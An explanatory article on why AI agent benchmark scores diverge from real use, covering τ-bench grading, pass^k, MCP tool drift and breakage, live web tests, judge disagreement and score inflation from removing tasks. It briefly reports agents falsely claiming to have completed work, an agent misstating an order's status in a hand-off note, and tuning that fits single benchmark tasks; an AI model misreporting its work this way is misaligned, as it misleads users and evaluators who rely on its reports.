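# Why benchmark scores for AI agents often fail to predict performance in real use

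## How agents are tested and what a score holds fixed

An AI agent is a language model run by a program that lets it take several steps and call tools to finish a task. Companies use agents to handle customer-service requests, repair software, search the web and operate websites. Developers and buyers judge agents mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a rule for deciding whether the agent succeeded at each. The headline score is usually the share of tasks solved. Agents often do worse in real use than on benchmarks. Tools return different answers from the ones in the test, websites change, and people ask for things that no test task covered. Researchers have tried to measure the gap by re-running old tool calls, testing on live websites, changing one condition at a time, having real people use the agents, auditing the grading and observing agents at work.

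### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. The rest of the agent is the scaffold, the program around the model, which includes its instructions, tools, memory and the loop that runs it. Many authors call this the "harness". A tool call is a request the agent sends to outside software, such as a search engine, a database or a booking system.

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) explains a tool call with a question about today's weather. The model starts its answer with "It is" and then, instead of guessing, writes the name of a tool, check_weather, followed by brackets for any inputs. When that text appears, the writing pauses and the tool runs. The weather server returns "sunny", which replaces the call in the model's text, and the model continues writing from there. A weather lookup only reads information, but other tools can post a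 message, cancel a flight or send a refund, and mistakes with those are harder to undo.

The weather server can answer because it has an API, an interface through which other programs send it requests. The API fixes what those requests look like, including the names and order of the inputs. Since every service has its own API, developers have settled on a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a service that uses this standard to offer tools to agents. The Model Context Protocol specification (2025) describes servers as services that "provide context and capabilities" to the application in which the model runs.

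Whether a program counts as an agent is a matter of degree. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) treat a system as more of an agent the less supervision it needs and the more the model controls the order of the steps. Anyone who tests an agent tests the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains, even when the published table lists only the model's name.

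### One task from τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service test, is a useful example because it has every part of a test that the later evidence concerns. It sets tasks in two fictional businesses, 115 in an online shop and 50 in an airline. The shop has a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent there gets 15 tools, seven of which can change the database, and a written policy that sets out what it may do. A second language model, gpt-4-0613, plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see. A model used in this way is called a simulated user.

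In one of the shop tasks, the simulated user is instructed to play Yusuf Rossi, who has received an order and wants to exchange two items. He wants to swap his keyboard for one with clicky switches, and his thermostat, which works with Apple's system, for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with a coloured backlight, he will take one with no backlight. He is "detail-oriented" and wants everything dealt with in one go.

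The agent in the published transcript runs on gpt-4o, the best of the twelve models that Yao and colleagues tried. The customer opens by saying he has a couple of exchanges to make. The policy requires the agent to verify his identity, so it asks for his email address. He declines and gives his name and postcode instead, and the agent uses a tool call to find his account. The customer asks to exchange the keyboard first. The agent looks up the order, which is marked "delivered", and then the 20 versions of the keyboard. The version he wants is out of stock, so the agent offers two others. He picks the one without a backlight and confirms, and the agent sends the exchange request.

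That was a mistake, because the policy allows only one exchange call per order and tells the agent to collect all the items into a list before making it. The call changed the order's status to "exchange requested". When the customer brings up the thermostat, the agent finds the right one and he agrees, but the second exchange call returns an error because the tool only accepts orders marked as delivered. The agent then passes him to a human colleague and wrongly insists in a note that the order is still marked as delivered.

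The grader now takes over. A grader is the rule, program, model or person that decides whether the agent succeeded, and here it is a short program. It compares the final database with the one that the correct action, a single exchange of both items, would have left behind. The keyboard is right, the thermostat is missing, and the agent scores zero. There is no half credit. In full, the score for an attempt is

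$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is the database comparison. The second applies when the customer also wanted to know something: for a shopper who asks how much money each of two options would save, the program searches the agent's messages for the figures "54.04" and "41.64".

This kind of grading is fast and requires no subjective judgment, but it is based only on the outcome of the conversation. Yao and colleagues themselves point out that an agent may pass even if it breaks the policy by sending a refund without first asking the customer to confirm.

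In 2024 gpt-4o solved 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks, but later models have come close to the maximum score. The design is still in use. In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind the original benchmark, released *𝜏³-Bench*, which corrected many of the old tasks and added a banking domain with 698 documents to search. GPT-5.2, the best model at the time, solved about 25% of the banking tasks.

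### Six things that a score depends on

Yusuf Rossi's zero came out of a particular arrangement, and someone chose each part of it. Real use can change every one of them.

| What the score depends on | In the Yusuf Rossi task | In a real shop |
|---|---|---|
| Model and scaffold | gpt-4o, with the policy as its instructions and a limit of 30 actions | The vendor updates the model; a developer rewrites the instructions or adds tools |
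| Choice of tasks | 115 requests written and checked by hand | Customers bring requests nobody thought of, in other proportions |
| Environment state | The same starting database on every attempt | Stock, prices and the tools themselves change from day to day |
| User | A language model following a hidden instruction | People who forget things, lose patience or change their minds |
| Grader | A comparison with one correct final database | The customer, or an accountant some weeks later |
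| Number of attempts | At least three per task, averaged | One per customer, over thousands of customers |

Environment state means everything outside the agent that affects the result, such as database contents, web pages and the date. τ-bench fixes even the date and time, which in its airline tasks are always 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024.

The simulated user's behavior can also affect the result. Yao and colleagues rightly count the Rossi failure as a wrong decision by the agent. But the simulated user had been instructed to want everything done in one go, and it raised the two items one at a time. A customer who named both at the start might well have got both from the same agent. Researchers have since run τ-bench tasks with real people as the customers.

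The evidence on how much the scaffold affects an agent's score is mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested three models in each of the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench. Changing only the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 0.267 and changed how the models ranked. However, they ran only 15 tasks for each pairing of model and scaffold, once each, so the largest change amounts to four tasks, and they say that chance alone could produce differences of about that size.

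A larger experiment found that the scaffold had almost no effect on success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports results for three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7%, and the scaffold 0.3%. The scaffold mostly affected cost, with one model using 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. These shares depend on what is compared, and the model's share was small partly because the three models were similar in strength. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) probably gives the best explanation of the conflicting results, which is that scaffolds do affect success in particular pairings with models, but whether they help or hurt depends on the model. A buyer therefore cannot assume that the scaffold is harmless or correct for it by adjusting every score by the same amount.

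Changing the tasks can affect scores far more. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes newly generated tasks in the same business areas as τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to τ-bench. Gemini-3-flash scored between 0.82 and 0.94 in nearly all the conditions with the corrected old tasks, and between 0.28 and 0.61 on the new ones. The method aims to produce harder and more varied tasks, so the drop doesn't estimate how much worse the model would do with ordinary customers. It does show that a score near the maximum on one set of tasks isn't a measure of how well the model handles airline or shop work in general.

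The environment and the grader can also be wrong. Terminal-Bench tests agents on work at a computer's command line, and its maintainers repaired a number of its tasks between versions 2.0 and 2.1. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80% on one repaired task and from 5% to 69% on another. On a third, it fell from 53% to 37%, because a broken setup had left the grader with no correct answer to compare against, and it had been passing work that it should have failed. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page warns that 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks have known faults, such as incorrect answer keys or contradictory policies. The program that compares results with the expected answers seems sound. When Zhang and colleagues replayed a successful conversation through it, the conversation passed, and when they corrupted one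 database change, it failed. The problem is in the expected answers that people wrote. Anthropic describes how Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on a τ²-bench airline task because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

### One attempt and many

Most leaderboards report single-attempt success, the average share of attempts that succeed. Yao and colleagues added a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate attempts, averaged over the tasks. A shop needs a measure like this because it wants its agent to handle a given problem reliably for every customer who has it.

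To estimate it, one runs each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes, c. Then

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick k of the n attempts, and the numerator is the number of those picks that contain only successes. If three of four attempts succeed, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 0.5.

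Squaring the observed success rate, which gives 0.56 here, overestimates pass^2 on average. If an agent solves a task half the time, its true pass^2 is 25%. Over two attempts, the squared observed rate is 100% a quarter of the time, 25% half the time and zero otherwise, which averages 37.5%. The formula above averages exactly 25%.

Suppose two agents both score 90% on single attempts. The first has a 90% chance of success on every task, so its chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at the same task, its pass^8, is 0.9^8, or about 43%. The second always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass^8 is 90%. A leaderboard of single-attempt scores shows them as equal. But a shop could learn which requests the second agent fails and send those to its staff, which it couldn't do with the first agent because that one may fail on any request.

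If attempts are independent and an agent's average success is m, its pass^k lies between $m^k$, when it is equally likely to fail every task, and $m$, when it always fails the same tasks and always passes the rest. For gpt-4o on the shop tasks, m was 61.2%, which puts pass^8 between 2% and 61%. Yao and colleagues measured a little under 25%, so gpt-4o was more likely to fail some tasks than others, but it also failed tasks that it could sometimes do.

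Every repetition counted in pass^k starts from the same instruction and the same database, and only the wording of the conversation varies. An agent could therefore have a perfect pass^8 and still fail when the shop renames a field in its order system.

### Three claims that a score may support

People use the same number to argue that one agent is better than another, that an agent will succeed at a given rate, or that it is safe to rely on. Whether the number can carry any of these outside the test is a question of predictive validity, which is how well a test result forecasts results on tasks or conditions outside the test. (Researchers have formal measures for it.)

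The claim that one agent is better than another is the easiest of the three to support. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29,923 runs from nine benchmarks, including τ-bench's airline tasks. It estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variation that affects a ranking reflects lasting differences between the agents or models being ranked. The figure was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete agents, meaning a given model in a given scaffold. For the underlying models it was between 0.148 and 0.841, because some models' ranks depended on the scaffold they ran in. A company choosing between two finished products can therefore trust the ranking more than a researcher comparing two models can. Even the high figures apply only to new tasks that resemble the benchmark's own, and the paper says they do not make a benchmark representative of all real-world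 uses.

Predicting how often an agent will succeed requires more assumptions than ranking it against other agents. If a benchmark's tasks are too easy, every agent's score rises but the order stays the same, so the ranking is still correct even though the percentages are wrong. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark they checked. A shop that reads "85%" as a forecast for its own customers also assumes that they ask for the same things, in the same proportions, as the task writers imagined.

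The score reflects safety least of all, because an average counts all failures alike. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used a language model to help them search agents' logs from several benchmarks, and found agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. On τ-bench, that error counts as one failed task, the same as when gpt-4o exchanged Yusuf Rossi's keyboard but handed him to a human for the thermostat.

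## How fast tool outputs and interfaces change

An agent's score measures its performance with the tools as they were on the day of the test. To find out how long the tools stay the same, researchers save agents' tool calls and repeat them weeks or months later. The repeated calls don't involve a language model, so any difference in the results comes from the tools or the computer that runs them.

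Drift means a call still works but returns something different, as when a weather lookup returns "sunny" in March and "rain" in April. Breakage means the call no longer works, or the service now requires a different format.

### The ToolBench check of 2024

ToolBench, released in 2023, asked agents to complete tasks with thousands of real web APIs. Within months its results had become hard to reproduce. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reran four of the original methods with ToolBench's published settings, and all four got lower pass rates than before. When GPT-4 Turbo was then used to write calls to the APIs, only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. Most of the others failed because the API was unavailable, and some because the caller lacked authorisation.

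Some of the other 55.6% failed because of errors in the benchmark's own copy of the documentation, which Guo and colleagues later fixed, rather than because the APIs had broken since the release. A single scan also can't distinguish an API that stopped working from one that never worked.

Researchers tested whether broken tools could lower a score by switching off 10%, 20% and 50% of the tools that still worked, so that each returned a message saying it had found nothing useful. The agents' scores fell considerably, although the agents had not changed.

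Dead tools probably don't explain the whole gap from the published figures, because the grader was unstable too. ToolBench used GPT-3.5 to decide whether each task was solvable and whether the agent had solved it. When Guo and colleagues ran one method three times, its pass rate was 50.5%, 46.5% and 55.0%. Over six runs on the same 200 tasks, the number the grader classified as solvable ranged from 116 to 168. The grader also automatically passed the agent on any task it classified as unsolvable, so a dead tool could in principle raise a score. In response, Guo and colleagues stored old tool outputs and simulated the missing ones.

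### Re-running recorded calls in 2026

In 2026 the developers of a benchmark for MCP tools did a similar check with a better method. They had built their tasks from recordings of agents that succeeded on live MCP servers, so they knew that each task had been solvable and what every tool had returned. They took up to three recordings per server, 246 in all, and repeated the calls.

Of 1,326 calls, the study excluded 28 that could have changed data and 40 that needed unavailable credentials or files. Another 320 failed for unidentified reasons. That left 938 calls, on 113 servers, with classifiable outcomes. Of these, 33% returned the same result as before, 67% drifted, and 0.4% broke because of a changed interface or missing data.

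| Type of server | Calls | Identical | Drifted | Broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 29 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Finance and markets | 74 | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| AI and agent tools | 115 | 36% | 64% | 0% |
| Geography and weather | 30 | 27% | 60% | 13% |
| Law and compliance | 432 | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Government statistics | 61 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Science and health | 47 | 19% | 81% | 0% |
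| All, including types not listed | 938 | 33% | 67% | 0.4% |

The differences between types are large, but some rows are based on very few calls. The 90% for developer tools represents 26 of 29 calls. Law servers supplied 46% of all calls, and most of those servers came from one publisher. Without them, the overall share of identical results would be just under 40%.

The breakage figure is much less certain than the drift figure. The 0.4% amounts to about four calls, all to geography and weather servers. The developers retried failed calls only once, so they couldn't tell whether a service was down permanently or briefly. The figure excludes 320 unexplained failures. If all of them were permanent, breakage would be 26%, though drift would still be about twice as common. On security servers, 69 calls failed without explanation and only 7 succeeded.

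The protocol doesn't give the time between the recordings and the re-run, so readers can't calculate a rate of change from the 33%. Measuring that rate would require replays with dates.

### Eleven weeks of dated replays

In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) called 59 tools on 16 MCP servers and repeated the same calls eleven times over 77 days. They removed timestamps and request numbers from the responses, then scored how much each one differed from the original, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (completely different). They also made every call three times at the start to measure how much each tool's answers varied when no time had passed. This control, which the 2026 re-run lacked, turned out to matter a lot.

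After one day, 12 tools returned different outputs. Six of these outputs differed no more than they did between back-to-back calls, and two others differed because of faults in the measuring program. The remaining four had drifted, but three of those came from weather tools, whose outputs are expected to change.

The fourth tool recommended pages from Amazon's documentation for its cloud service, and its answers gradually drifted from the original. The difference was 0.10 after a day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 after 55 days. The server's version number stayed the same throughout, and the other two tools on that server didn't change.

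Three more tools drifted for a different reason. Chen and colleagues had to reinstall some of the servers before the 22-day replay. They installed the same versions as before, but the servers depend on a software library whose version is not fixed, and the reinstallation brought in a different release of it. This changed the tools' error messages. Developers often "pin" software to a fixed version number so that it stays the same, but pinning the servers would not have prevented this change.

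In total 7 of the 59 tools drifted, or 12%, and the number didn't rise between day 22 and day 77. (Chen and colleagues left out an eighth, which lists the folders a server may open. Its answer changed because someone had renamed something on the researchers' own computer.)

The gap between 12% of tools and 67% of calls comes largely from how each team counted changes and which tools it called. Chen and colleagues counted a tool only if its output changed by more than its usual variation, while the 2026 re-run counted any call whose result didn't match. Several of the servers Chen and colleagues used worked with local files or code histories, which change only when somebody edits them, while the re-run relied heavily on searches of live databases. Chen and colleagues also used machine-generated inputs, and ten of the 35 tools that gave steady answers at the start had answered every call with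 an error. A search tool that gets a meaningless query can return the same error every week even if everything in its index changes. So 12% is probably too low for the questions people actually ask, and 67% overstates the changes that matter.

### Servers that stop working and tools that get rewritten

Breakage looks far more common when researchers don't limit their sample to servers on which an agent has already succeeded. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 1,869 remotely hosted MCP servers weekly for three months in *MCPEvol-Bench*. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. More than a quarter were already failing at the start, so decay explains only part of the low final level, but a fall of 20.7 percentage points in twelve weeks is still fast. The most common errors were rejected requests and internal server failures, which Liu and colleagues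 attribute to conflicts between updated components.

Servers outside a hosting platform may disappear even faster. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites an audit by Padilla in which 41.6% of confirmed internet-facing servers vanished within three days. In the paper's own random sample from the registry, the official public list of MCP servers, more servers dropped out because they never started than for any other reason.

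These figures are consistent with the 0.4%, because a benchmark's developers choose servers that run, and companies that buy an agent will usually connect it to services that someone maintains. The rate for a random server has little bearing on an established shop's order system and is more relevant to agents that pick their own tools from a public list.

The tools on servers that remain available also change. Liu and colleagues examined 9,273 versions of 515 servers, an average of 18 per server, and compared each server's first version with its latest. Of the tools in the first versions, 32.5% had been modified and 22.1% removed, a total of 54.6%. These shares cover each server's whole published history, so they aren't monthly rates. The researchers also excluded servers they couldn't run, and those may have changed more.

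The changes counted as "modified" vary widely in importance. In the published packages, developers most often reworded a tool's description. On the hosting platform, they more often reworded an input's description or added an optional input. None of these changes breaks old calls, but removing a tool or newly requiring an input does. Even so, rewording a description can change an agent's behavior when the tool itself is the same, because the agent reads descriptions to decide which tool to use. Experiments have measured the size of this effect.

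A developer can't use the registry to check whether a tool has changed, because the registry has no place for tool definitions. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of all 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026, found no tool definitions in any of their 72,606 version records.

Existing registry entries seem to change much less than the software behind them. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed 19,099 entries for 89 days. About three quarters never changed, and only 133 were missing at the end. Bharti warns that this doesn't show the tools are stable, since a server's tools can change while its entry stays the same.

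### Why drift is harder to notice than breakage

When a tool breaks, the agent gets an error message that anyone reading the log can see, but a tool's output or interface can also change without causing an error, which leaves the log looking normal.

One task in the 2026 benchmark asks the agent to compare Apple, Microsoft and Google, using the latest information on their shares, their most recent quarterly earnings and a year of prices. Suppose a benchmark had stored the correct answer in May. By August, all three companies would have published new earnings. An agent that reported the new figures would then fail, even if the tools worked perfectly, because the grader would compare them with the old ones. An agent that ignored the tools and repeated May's figures from memory would pass, and its score would make it look better at using tools. The 2026 benchmark avoids this problem by checking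 whether the agent made the right kinds of tool calls instead of comparing its final answer with a stored one.

Drift can also change what a call does. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares two releases of GitHub's MCP server, which agents use to manage software projects. Both releases accept a call that creates a repository, a place to store code, by giving only its name. Version 1.3 makes that repository public, and version 1.4 makes it private. An agent that never sets the visibility could pass every test on the newer release and publish a company's code on the older one. Developers do go back to older releases, for example when an update causes trouble. Microsoft's server for its Azure cloud had a similar change. Leaving out one setting used to turn public network access on, and later turned it off.

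### How much drift matters

Most tasks need several pieces of information, so drift adds up. Suppose that a stored answer depends on three live reads and that each has a 33% chance of returning what it returned when someone wrote the answer. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are unchanged is

$$0.33^3 \approx 0.04$$

or about 4%. With the 90% that the developer tools reached, it is $0.90^3 \approx 0.73$, or 73%. A benchmark made from code tools could therefore keep most of its answers for a while, and one made from live searches could lose nearly all of them.

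But the reads are probably not independent. Some of the law servers in the 2026 re-run reproduced perfectly and others almost never did, and 71% of the benchmark's tasks use only one server. In the extreme case, where a third of servers never change and the rest always do, a task with three reads on one server has a 33% chance of being unchanged, compared with 4% if the reads were independent. Most tasks presumably fall between these two cases.

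Bharti's registry data shows how large this error can be. On a typical day, about 1.5% of entries changed. Compounding that rate over 30 days, as if entries changed independently, gives an estimate of 35.8% of entries changed. The actual figure was 11.9%, because the same entries kept changing, and the 5% that changed most often accounted for 61% of all changes. The entries contain only short descriptions and version details, so these rates don't apply to tool outputs, but compounding a daily rate for tool outputs in this way would be the same mistake.

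A changed result also doesn't always mean a changed answer. One documentation search in Chen and colleagues' sample ranked its results so differently from one call to the next that it scored between 0.83 and 1.00 even with no time between calls. An exact comparison would report drift there on any day, even though an agent could often find the same answer in either list. The 67% is therefore an upper limit on the share of classified calls where the correct answer might have changed. The real share is unknown because the re-run compared the results with the recordings and did not work out the answers again.

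The size of a difference between outputs also doesn't determine whether a stored answer is still correct. Chen and colleagues had a tool return 40 records at once with a single field changed, and the difference score was 0.002. If that field is the price the user asked about, the stored answer is wrong. Reordering a list of search results can produce a score close to 1 without changing the answer.

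Much of this drift is harmless in real use, since a person who asks for a share price wants today's. But it makes answers harder to grade and a score from March harder to compare with one from September. Changes like GitHub's are more worrying because they alter what the agent does to somebody's data. Neither the 2026 re-run nor the dated replays measured how common such changes are, since both left out calls that could change anything.

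## Tests on live websites

Companies design websites for people and change them at any time, so an agent that works in a browser faces the same drift and breakage as one that calls tools. Some benchmarks still use live tests, in which the agent works on real websites as they are on the day. The agent sees the same pages a user would, but nobody can repeat the test exactly.

### How a live test works

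A typical task, from *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024), is to find top-rated upcoming adventure films on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. The scaffold opens a browser and sends the model a screenshot or a text version of the page. The model chooses what to click or type, and the scaffold does it and sends back the new page. This continues until the agent stops or reaches a step limit.

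The correct films change from week to week, so a stored answer would soon be wrong. Pan and colleagues instead check for "key nodes", the steps that every route to the goal must include. Here those are opening the page of upcoming films, then filtering for adventure and sorting by popularity in either order. Where possible, the grader identifies a key node by its web address, because a redesign is more likely to change the buttons than the address. Other live tests have a person or a language model judge the screenshots and the list of actions.

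A live website can still change between two runs. A shop may sell out of the only item that fits the request, or raise its price above the user's limit. A redesign may move a filter to another menu. The site may start to require a login, show different pages to visitors from another country, or present a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block bots. Pan and colleagues recommend that testers connect to the internet from the same location each time.

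Changes to the web between tests can distort even a company's comparison of its own models. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported a score of 82.7% for the new model on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, against 65.8% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 later than GPT-5.2 and warns that the scores also reflect changes in its search system and the "state of the internet", so some of the 17-point gain may not come from the model.

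Scores vary over shorter periods too. When Pan and colleagues ran six models three times each on 104 live tasks, the standard deviation of the success rate was between 1.1 and 4.0 percentage points. That variation includes both the models' randomness and any changes in the websites, and there is no way to tell from these runs how much each contributed.

### How quickly web tasks expire

Pan and colleagues built their live test, Mind2Web-Live, from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks with saved copies of web pages. They first left out every task that mentioned a specific date or time. About a year after Mind2Web's release, they tried 780 of the remaining tasks on the real websites and found that 96 of them, or 12%, no longer applied. They dropped another 142 that were ambiguous or had key nodes that were hard to define, which left 542. The share of expired tasks in Mind2Web as a whole is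 probably higher than 12%, because that figure excludes tasks like booking a flight for a date in 2023, which are certain to expire.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, later checked 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated reference route. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 12% expiry rate, because it includes tasks that may still be possible by a new route, and because Xue and colleagues didn't first exclude tasks with dates.

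Someone has to keep repairing a live test for as long as people use it. Pan and colleagues fixed 18 tasks in three months, about 3% of their collection, and each repair took around half the human effort of preparing the original task. Xue and colleagues released Online-Mind2Web, a live test with 300 tasks, in April 2025. According to the dataset's page (OSU NLP Group, *Online-Mind2Web*), the maintainers updated 36 of them, or 12%, that November because they were no longer valid or led to CAPTCHAs. The updated tasks carry a date in their labels, but a paper that gives only the benchmark's name could have used either version.

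Saved pages don't expire, but they can mislead about which agent is better. On 40 tasks, MindAct, a model trained on Mind2Web's saved pages, chose the recorded next step 44.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for GPT-4. On the live sites, GPT-4 reached 41.1% of the key nodes and MindAct only 25.5%. Grading partly explains this reversal, because the saved-page test accepts only the recorded route, while the live test accepts others. GPT-4 completed only one more whole task on the live sites than MindAct, four compared with three.

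### Why scores fell on Online-Mind2Web

By early 2025 several developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, the most widely used live test at the time. It has 643 tasks on only 15 websites. Its creators adapted some tasks from Mind2Web and had a language model generate more. Xue and colleagues suspected that the tasks were too easy, so they built a simple agent that sends one query to Google, opens one of the results and looks for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks without using the websites' own menus or filters.

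Online-Mind2Web was designed to include harder tasks on more sites. It has 300 tasks covering 136 sites. Of these, 167 come from Mind2Web, another 24 are rewritten Mind2Web tasks, 34 come from Mind2Web-Live and 75 are new tasks for popular websites. The benchmark excludes ambiguous tasks and websites with strong protection against automated visitors. Tasks are rated easy if a person needs at most five steps (83 tasks), medium for six to ten (143) and hard for eleven or more (74). The simple search agent solved 22% of a sample of 100 tasks, including about half of the easy tasks and 3% of the hard ones.

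Xue and colleagues then tested six agents, starting each task on the right website and telling the agent not to use Google. At least two people judged every run, and a third settled disagreements. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3%. The other four scored between 28.0% and 30.7%. OpenAI had reported 87% for Operator on WebVoyager, about 26 points higher than in this test. The company Browser Use had reported 89% for its agent on WebVoyager, about 59 points higher than in this test.

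The grading and the rule about Google also changed, so the falls don't measure task difficulty alone. Browser Use's earlier score came from WebVoyager's automatic judge, a language model that reads the agent's final answer. Agents sometimes claim to have done things they haven't, and the judge often accepts these claims. The simple search agent's result is better evidence that the tasks are harder, because the agent used the same method on both benchmarks and its success rate still fell by more than half.

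The paper also says that several newer agents did worse than SeeAct, an agent from early 2024, but this reads too much into small differences. SeeAct scored 30.7% and Browser Use's agent 30.0%, a gap of two tasks in 300. Because of cost, SeeAct, Browser Use's agent and Agent-E were limited to 25 steps, while Claude Computer Use 3.7 was limited to 50 and ran with its extended reasoning switched off. More steps or extended reasoning might have raised some of the low scores, especially on the hard tasks.

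Having people judge every run is slow, so the team also built an automatic judge, WebJudge. A language model first lists the task's requirements, such as a price range or a number of bedrooms. It then rates each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps those rated 3 or higher. Finally, it uses those screenshots and the list of the agent's actions, but not the agent's final answer, to decide whether the agent succeeded.

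With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, and its success rates differed from theirs by an average of 3.8 points. Success rates can be close even when many individual judgments are wrong, because runs wrongly marked as successes offset runs wrongly marked as failures. WebJudge put Operator's success rate at 58.3% and people put it at 61.3%, but they agreed on only 83.7% of the runs and disagreed on about 49 of the 300 tasks. If the people were right, WebJudge marked about 29 successful runs as failures and about 20 failed runs as successes.

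Later judges have agreed with people more often on the same runs. *WebRetriever* (2026) describes one that also examines the requests a page sends to its server, which can show whether a filter took effect. This judge agreed with people on 97.0% of runs by three of the older agents, compared with 87.0% for WebJudge with o4-mini. Some of the improvement may come from the judge's newer model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

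### The best scores of 2026

Agents have scored much higher since Operator's 61.3%. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% using only screenshots. The highest score is 97%, for Browser Use's cloud agent. In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, Müller, the company's chief executive, attributes that score largely to letting the agent write Python code to extract data from pages.

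It is much harder to say which of the two agents is better. Browser Use graded its own runs on all 300 tasks with its own judge, and published the prompts, results and judgments. Müller complains that OpenAI published no judge, scaffold or task-level results. OpenAI's figure of 92.8% also can't come from a single run of 300 tasks, because 278 successes would give 92.7% and 279 would give 93.0%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs or used a different number of tasks.

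The benchmark's rules would resolve some of this if everyone followed them. OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* tells developers to start from the given website, use WebJudge with o4-mini, and keep the agent's final answer from the judge. Müller argues that withholding the answer no longer works, because an agent may collect thousands of items with code, and a judge that sees only screenshots will conclude that the agent made them up. Withholding the answer prevents false passes for agents that claim success they didn't achieve, but it can cause false failures for agents whose work never appears on the screen.

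For several newer agents, the gap between WebJudge's scores and human scores is much larger than the original 3.8 points. The table's first two rows come from Xue and colleagues. The others are results from Yutori, the developer of Navigator, and appear in the list of published scores in Steel's *Online-Mind2Web*.

| Agent | Judged by people | Judged by WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% |
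| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% |
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

The choice of judge even changes how agents rank. Human judges scored Claude 4.0 six points above Claude 4.5, while WebJudge scored it almost twelve points below. Scores for the same agent can also differ between lists. Steel gives an agent called TinyFish 90%, while Müller gives it 81%.

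Tuning on the benchmark is another concern. Browser Use improved its agent by having Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, repeatedly change it and test it on Browser Use's evaluation platform. Müller acknowledges that this process tends to produce fixes for single tasks, but reports rejecting many of them and checking the results on tasks not used in the process. The 97% could still be somewhat higher than the agent would score on new tasks of the same kind.

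Independent runs in a shared setup would help, but they are expensive. Kapoor and colleagues spent an average of more than $450 per run on Online-Mind2Web, the most of any of their nine benchmarks. They skipped Claude Opus 4.1 because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Princeton HAL's results page, *Online Mind2Web*, warned in October 2026 that double counting had inflated the reported costs. The best score on their leaderboard was 42.33%, according to Steel, for GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues have stopped adding new models.

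With scores this close to the maximum, developers have begun to move to harder tasks. Browser Use's *Best model for browser agents* (2026), updated in late October, scores each of 180 live tasks against a weighted list of criteria. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 81.3 out of 100, which is a points total and not the percentage of tasks it completed.

### How removing tasks changed a score

Müller says many companies remove tasks they consider impossible before they report a score. Readers can calculate how much this affects scores from *Back to Basics* (October 2026), in which Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues ran one of their agents on all 643 WebVoyager tasks and then removed 107 of them in three steps.

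| Reason for removal | Tasks removed | Tasks left |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier papers had treated the task as impossible | 48 | 595 |
| Cambridge Dictionary blocked the researchers' network | 43 | 552 |
| The wording was out of date | 16 | 536 |

The agent had succeeded on 60.3% of the full set, which is 388 tasks. The automatic judge had passed 17 of the 107 removed tasks, so the new score is

$$\frac{388-17}{643-107}=\frac{371}{536}\approx 69.2\%$$

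The agent gained 8.9 points without solving anything new. For comparison, the paper's new training method added 5.6 points to the WebVoyager score of an agent that already had a separate planner.

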